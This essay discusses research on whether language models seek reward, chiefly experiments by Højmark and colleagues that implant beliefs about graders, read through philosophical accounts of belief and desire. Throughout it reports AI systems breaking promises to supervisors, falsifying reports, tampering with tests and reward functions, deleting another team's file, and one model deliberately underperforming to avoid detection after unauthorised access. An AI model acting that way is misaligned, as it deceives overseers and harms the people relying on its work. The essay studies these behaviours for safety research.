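Højmark and colleagues, at OpenAI and Apollo Research, call a model reward-seeking to the extent that it represents its grader and acts on beliefs about what the grader rewards. The grader can be a reward model during training, the scoring program of a test, or a monitor after release, so a model can be reward-seeking even when it is receiving no reward. An agent that gets high scores without representing a grader is not reward-seeking. One example is an agent that played a boat-racing game by circling endlessly to hit targets for points instead of finishing the race.

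Turner's reward optimizer could be just a set of habits, in which case it would have no beliefs for Whyte's principle to apply to. A reward-seeker, as Højmark and colleagues define it, acts on beliefs, so the principle can apply to it.

### Opposite beliefs in two copies

Their method is to change what a model believes about its grader and see whether its behaviour changes too. Suppose a corridor agent could learn from documents. We train one copy on documents in which the grader rewards the red door and the designers prefer the green one, and another copy on documents with the doors swapped.

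| What the agent wants | Grader pays for red, designers prefer green | Grader pays for green, designers prefer red |
|---|---|---|
| The grader's approval | Red door | Green door |
| To do what the designers prefer | Green door | Red door |
| The green door itself | Green door | Green door |

Højmark and colleagues used choices of programming style instead of doors. For example, a programmer can build a list in Python with a loop or with a more compact expression called a comprehension, and neither is more correct. For each preference, they wrote roughly 4,600 documents, such as news articles, memos and style guides, and trained the model to predict their text. They left out any examples of an AI system acting on the preference, because the model could have imitated them.

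Putting the grader's preference in the prompt would have been easier, but a model might not believe it or might recognise that it was being tested. In one run, GPT-5.5 recognised the test and wrote the code that the user would want.

Each model also has to learn two opposing preferences, because a model that learns only what the grader likes could infer that users like it too, and follow the grader's preference for the users' sake. Something similar happened in early experiments that taught only one preference. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned of a fictional European regulation that required comprehensions, concluded that the leadership must want to comply, and used comprehensions.

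The measure compares how often the two copies use a given style, in log-odds. If p is the rate when the grader wants the style and the other party doesn't, and q is the rate when their preferences are swapped, the gap is:

log [p / (1 − p)] − log [q / (1 − q)]

A positive gap means the model sides with the grader. Log-odds are useful because a rate already close to 0% or 100% can't move much further, however strongly the model responds.

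### Checking the method on known desires

To test the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three copies of OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b. One copy learned to follow users' preferences, one the grader's and one those of OpenAI's leadership. On short Python exercises, the method correctly identified whose preferences each copy followed. The copy that had learned to follow the grader's preferences used comprehensions 81 percentage points more often when the grader liked them and users didn't than in the reverse case.

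The results were less clear for the copy that had learned to please users. On three other coding tests, it leaned slightly towards the grader. Højmark and colleagues attribute this to the copy rather than the method. The original model already favoured the grader, and the extra training had moved it towards users on all four tests. This is plausible, but someone who didn't know the copy's history would have drawn the wrong conclusion from those three tests. The method is therefore more reliable for measuring change in a model than for measuring whose preferences matter most to it.

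### Promises kept and broken

Their main experiments used four checkpoints of OpenAI's reasoning model o3, not the version released in 2025. The checkpoints are copies of the model saved at different stages of a reinforcement learning run that aimed only to improve capabilities and included no safety training.

The experiment used 36 trained versions of each checkpoint, covering three features of programming style, both directions of preference, and every pairing of the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and European Union law. European Union law served as a control, since there is little reason for a model's Python code to depend on what that law requires. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the grader's advantage over each of the other three grew between the earliest and latest checkpoints, with a probability that rounds to 1. The pairings without the grader changed comparatively little, though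 they should have changed as well if later checkpoints had simply become more responsive to documents about anyone's preferences.

The trend didn't appear on coding tasks with an ethical dilemma, where the probability that the grader had gained relative to users was 0.17.

In a further experiment, on honesty, the model had to complete a coding task that required a file-editing tool. To get the access it needed, it had to promise a supervisor never to use that tool, so it had to either break the promise or fail at the task. In one set of documents, OpenAI's grader rewarded completing the task at all costs and OpenAI's leadership demanded honesty. The other set swapped these preferences. Højmark and colleagues ran each version about 300 times.

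| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The late checkpoint was already breaking the promise at close to the 87% rate before it learned from any of these documents, so the documents didn't make it dishonest. Its behavior changed greatly when it learned that the grader rewarded honesty, which led it to keep a promise it would usually have broken. At the early checkpoint, both sets of documents reduced promise-breaking, perhaps because both drew attention to honesty. The late checkpoint also responded much more than the early one in a second task, which pressured the model to falsify regulatory reports.

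Some of the model's written reasoning fits this interpretation. In one run, the late checkpoint noted that the leadership treats broken commitments as failures, wrote "Would grader mark that as a pass?" and then broke its promise. Højmark and colleagues picked this example because it was striking, so it doesn't show how common such reasoning is.

### Other explanations for the trend

The late checkpoint mentions the documents' contents in its reasoning more often than the early one, which might alone explain its stronger response. Højmark and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis of programming style using only answers whose reasoning correctly recalled a preference. The grader's advantage still grew, with a probability of at least 0.997 in each pairing. But on ten of the 14 tests, this restriction left at most 1.1% of the early checkpoint's answers, so the check relies on few cases.

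The trend also held when they compared answers with reasoning of similar length, and when they used raw percentages instead of log-odds. They haven't yet compared the grader with an authority closer to programming, such as Python's official style guide, so the trend might arise because a model that has become a better programmer associates code with graders more readily than with users or executives. The results on honesty are harder to explain this way.

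The evidence for the trend comes from a single training run, and mostly from short tasks. The experiments compare only a few parties, so something they left out, such as OpenAI's published specification for its models, could influence o3's behavior more than the grader does. Training on the documents also creates a new model, which might differ from the original in unintended ways.

Højmark and colleagues report that Anthropic found a representation of graders inside a newer model, Claude Fable 5. Pushing the model's activity away from this representation changed its behaviour and lowered its reward in training. This suggests that what Fable represented about graders helped cause its actions, though it doesn't show what Fable wanted.

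### Cheating without wanting reward

AI systems often cheat, but this may not show that they want reward. The UK's AI Security Institute reports in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* that it found cheating in all of its capability evaluations. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measures how often AI agents cheat across 25 scenarios. In late 2026 the rate was 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, gives 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, the highest rate. These figures are imprecise. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, also scored 4.1%, with a confidence interval from 1.2% to 7.8%.

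Gray Swan counts tampering with a scorer as cheating. It also counts achieving a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary that the agent should have respected. In one of Faisal's examples, an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using. We can explain this by a desire to free up space and too little concern for the other team, without mentioning a grader.

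A low rate of cheating is also weak evidence that a model doesn't want reward, because a model that wanted only approval, and believed that its grader punished cheating, would avoid cheating whenever it could.

Turner draws a similar distinction between optimizing reward and gaming a specification, which means finding an unintended way to score well. For example, a model may write the expected answers to a program's tests directly into the program. It may do this because it wants a high score, because it wants the tests to pass, or because training strengthened the habit. Turner thinks nearly all the cheating observed so far is specification gaming, and that the phrase "reward hacking" has misled people into treating it as evidence about what models want.

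An experiment on imitation also suggests that agents don't always cheat to win approval. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) let about 20,000 agents see their teammates' work. When agents saw a cheat labelled "accepted", 94% of them cheated too. Fewer copied a cheat labelled "rejected", so acceptance made some difference, but most still did, which is not what we would expect if they were cheating only to get their work accepted. They might have hoped that the cheat would be accepted the second time, but simple imitation explains the copying at least as well.

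Training a model to cheat can nevertheless make it more likely to follow its grader's preferences. Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, trained gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, by rewarding any code that passed its tests, regardless of how it passed. Both models learned to alter the tests. Højmark and colleagues then applied their method to the trained models and the originals. On the short Python exercises, where the grader preferred either loops or comprehensions, the average shift towards its preference was 33 percentage points in the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 in the trained version. In Kimi, it rose only from 2 to 15.

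A habit of altering tests wouldn't make a model adopt its grader's preferred kind of loop, so gpt-oss-120b seems to have learned something more general. Kimi's smaller shift suggests that a model can learn to cheat without learning much of this. After training on the documents, the cheating version of Kimi still edited the tests in 13% of runs of a separate coding task, while the cheating version of gpt-oss-120b did so in only 2%. The gpt-oss-120b version also had another method, writing code that gave a special answer to an impossible test. The comparison between the models isn't entirely fair, because the documents were about OpenAI's graders and leadership, which may be less relevant to a model from another company.

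### Reward without the task

Turner has made two public predictions about reward optimizers. The first is that no credible published result will show a system trained by reinforcement learning that meets three conditions. When forced to choose, the system must prefer getting the reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting the reward, more than 70% of the time and across a variety of tasks. This preference must come from ordinary training, not from instructions to maximise reward or training on examples of doing so. The system must also try to influence the reward signal itself, for example by altering the reward function or deceiving whatever assigns the reward.

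The second prediction is that any such behaviour might come from stories about AI systems that crave reward. To refute it, researchers would also have to find the behaviour in a model that had never read about AI, show that it remained after they removed the stereotype, or trace it to reinforcement learning alone.

Turner's main evidence is *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, a 2024 experiment in which Denison and colleagues at Anthropic tried to lead Claude in small steps to modify its own reward function. By Turner's count, Claude did so in 8 of 33,000 trials.

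This is good evidence that Claude wasn't pursuing the number that the reward function produced, at least if it understood that it could change the number. It is much weaker evidence about whether Claude wanted approval. A pupil who wants her teacher's good opinion gains nothing by forging her report card, because the forgery won't improve that opinion. A reward-seeker might similarly care about the grader's real judgement and have no interest in tampering. Or Claude might have wanted the number but expected somebody to notice the change. We can't tell which of these desires and beliefs Claude had from the rate alone, just as we couldn't tell what the corridor agent wanted and believed from its 100 runs.

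The promise experiment comes closer to the choice Turner describes. When the grader rewarded honesty, the model could keep its promise and win approval but fail the task, or break its promise and complete the task but lose approval. The late checkpoint kept its promise in 91% of runs, which looks like a preference for reward over completing the task. But the early checkpoint also did so in 76% of runs, so some of the promise-keeping may be due to the documents drawing attention to honesty. One could also argue that honesty had become part of the task. And the model didn't try to influence the grader, so the result doesn't refute Turner's prediction.

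In another test, the user asks for an odd number, but the prompt includes a note that the grader rewards even ones. Højmark and colleagues show a late o3 checkpoint satisfying the grader instead of the user. In their tests for reward-seeking, the two checkpoints took actions aimed at the grader in 39% to 42% of runs. This is common enough to worry developers, but well below Turner's 70%.

A model's statements about reward are not conclusive evidence that it pursues reward. Turner points out that a model that writes "to get higher reward, I should do X" might really want reward, but it might also be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well, repeating how AI systems talk in its training text, or treating reward as a means to something else.

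### Success semantics in reverse

Whyte's principle uses desires to identify beliefs, whereas Højmark and colleagues give a model a belief, observe what it does, and infer what it wants. This relies on Whyte's companion principle, which identifies a desire by what acting on it would achieve if the agent's beliefs were true. The late checkpoint's documents were fictional, so using comprehensions didn't please any grader. But it would have if the documents had been accurate, so we can take the behaviour as a sign that the model wants the grader's approval.

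The inference depends on knowing what the new belief is about. Højmark and colleagues checked this by asking their models which party preferred which style. The original gpt-oss-120b answered correctly at least 78% of the time for each preference. Treating these answers as evidence assumes that the model uses words such as "grader" and "user" in the ordinary way, so the experiment can't give Whyte an account of content that presupposes none. But it does supply the independent evidence about beliefs that Dokic and Engel asked for.

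The documents may have changed what the models wanted rather than what they believed. Each model read as much about another party who disliked comprehensions as about graders who love them, so any simple fondness for comprehensions should have cancelled out. But the experiment doesn't rule out that the documents gave the models a new desire to please graders, and that later checkpoints acquired this desire more easily. Even so, something in the later checkpoints made them readier to side with graders than with anyone else, and the most likely cause is the reinforcement learning between the earlier and later checkpoints.

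Once we know what a model desires, we can use that desire to work out the content of its beliefs. Suppose a late checkpoint has an inner state C that nobody implanted and that makes it add long comments to its code. Suppose also that the grader ignores these comments but they help the user. If the model adds them to please the grader, C means that the grader rewards long comments, and C is false. If the model adds them to help the user, C means that the comments will help her, and C is true.

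### For its own sake or as a means

Højmark and colleagues' definition covers models that want approval for its own sake and models that want it as a means, for instance to avoid having their goals changed by further training. Both kinds adjust to what they think the grader rewards, so the experiments with documents can't distinguish them.

One incident suggests that a high score isn't always a model's final aim. According to an Anthropic report cited by Højmark and colleagues, a Claude Mythos model got unauthorised access to the correct answers for a task, then deliberately submitted an imperfect solution, reasoning that a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". A model that simply wanted the highest score would have submitted the correct answers. Mythos gave up part of its score to avoid discovery, though possibly because discovery would cost it approval.

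A better test would be to convince a model that the grader's verdict has no consequences, for example because its developers are about to retire it whatever its score. The model should then stop trying to please the grader if it wants approval as a means to keeping its goals, but continue if it wants approval for its own sake.

Whether a model wants approval for its own sake or as a means has only a limited effect on the content of its beliefs. In either case, a belief that the grader rewards comprehensions helps the model get approval only if the grader does reward them. A model that wants approval as a means also needs a belief that approval will protect its goals, and this belief can be false even when the one about comprehensions is true.

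A model that wants approval for its own sake can't get it when there is no grader. Højmark and colleagues say that the approval it was tracking is then undefined. On Whyte's principle, it is simpler to say that the model's belief that some action will win approval is false, just as M is false if the corridor agent still wants reward after training. Højmark and colleagues define a grader broadly, which makes such cases rarer, since a monitor that checks a released model's work can also approve of it.

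### A desire that comes and goes

Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as a property of a model in a given kind of situation. A model might think about graders when writing code, because its training on code involved automatic tests, and think only about the user in an ordinary conversation. The weaker trend on some of their coding tasks fits this view, but it also fits the view that the desire is always there and the model sometimes fails to recall what the documents taught it. One could test which view is right by reminding the model of the grader's preference in a situation where it had seemed indifferent. If its behaviour changed, the desire was probably there already, though the reminder might also make the model suspect a test.

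A model can have definite beliefs even if its desires depend on the situation. Changing desires can even help make its beliefs definite, as having several goals did for the maze agent. A state that guides the model both when it tries to please a grader and when it tries to help a user is unlikely to be about graders alone.

### Beliefs about graders and beliefs about code

If a model wanted nothing except approval, it might seem that it could have beliefs only about graders. A state we took to be about its code would really be a belief that writing the code this way will win approval.

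A language model can avoid the problem because it can hold different beliefs about what a grader rewards. Suppose it has written a program that averages a list of numbers, and it has an inner state E that we would call the belief that the program crashes on an empty list. If it thinks the grader rewards accurate reports of faults, E leads it to report the crash. If it thinks the grader rewards tests that expose faults, E leads it to write a test with an empty list. If it thinks the grader will ask how the program behaves and check the answer, E leads it to answer that the program crashes. The model takes all these actions for approval, but each wins approval only if the program does crash on an empty list. Whyte's method of finding what success conditions have in common therefore gives E a content about the program.

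This works only if the grader's rewards depend on the facts about the code. Suppose the grader never runs the program and always rewards reports that sound careful. Reporting the crash then wins approval whether or not the program crashes, so E means at most that mentioning empty lists sounds careful.

Models that cheat on tests may have beliefs both about which answers are correct and about which answers pass. In the separate coding task that Højmark and colleagues gave to the cheating models, three tests check for correct answers and a fourth requires an answer that contradicts one of the others. A model can pass the fourth by adding a line such as "if x is 5, return 2" and computing everything else normally. To do this deliberately, it must keep track of what the correct program would return and what the faulty test requires. If it did not distinguish correct answers from answers that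 pass, it would have no reason to treat that input differently.

Experimenters could find out whether a real model reuses a single state in the way E requires. They could look for a state that tracks whether a program crashes on an empty list, change that state, and see whether the model's report, test and answer all change together.
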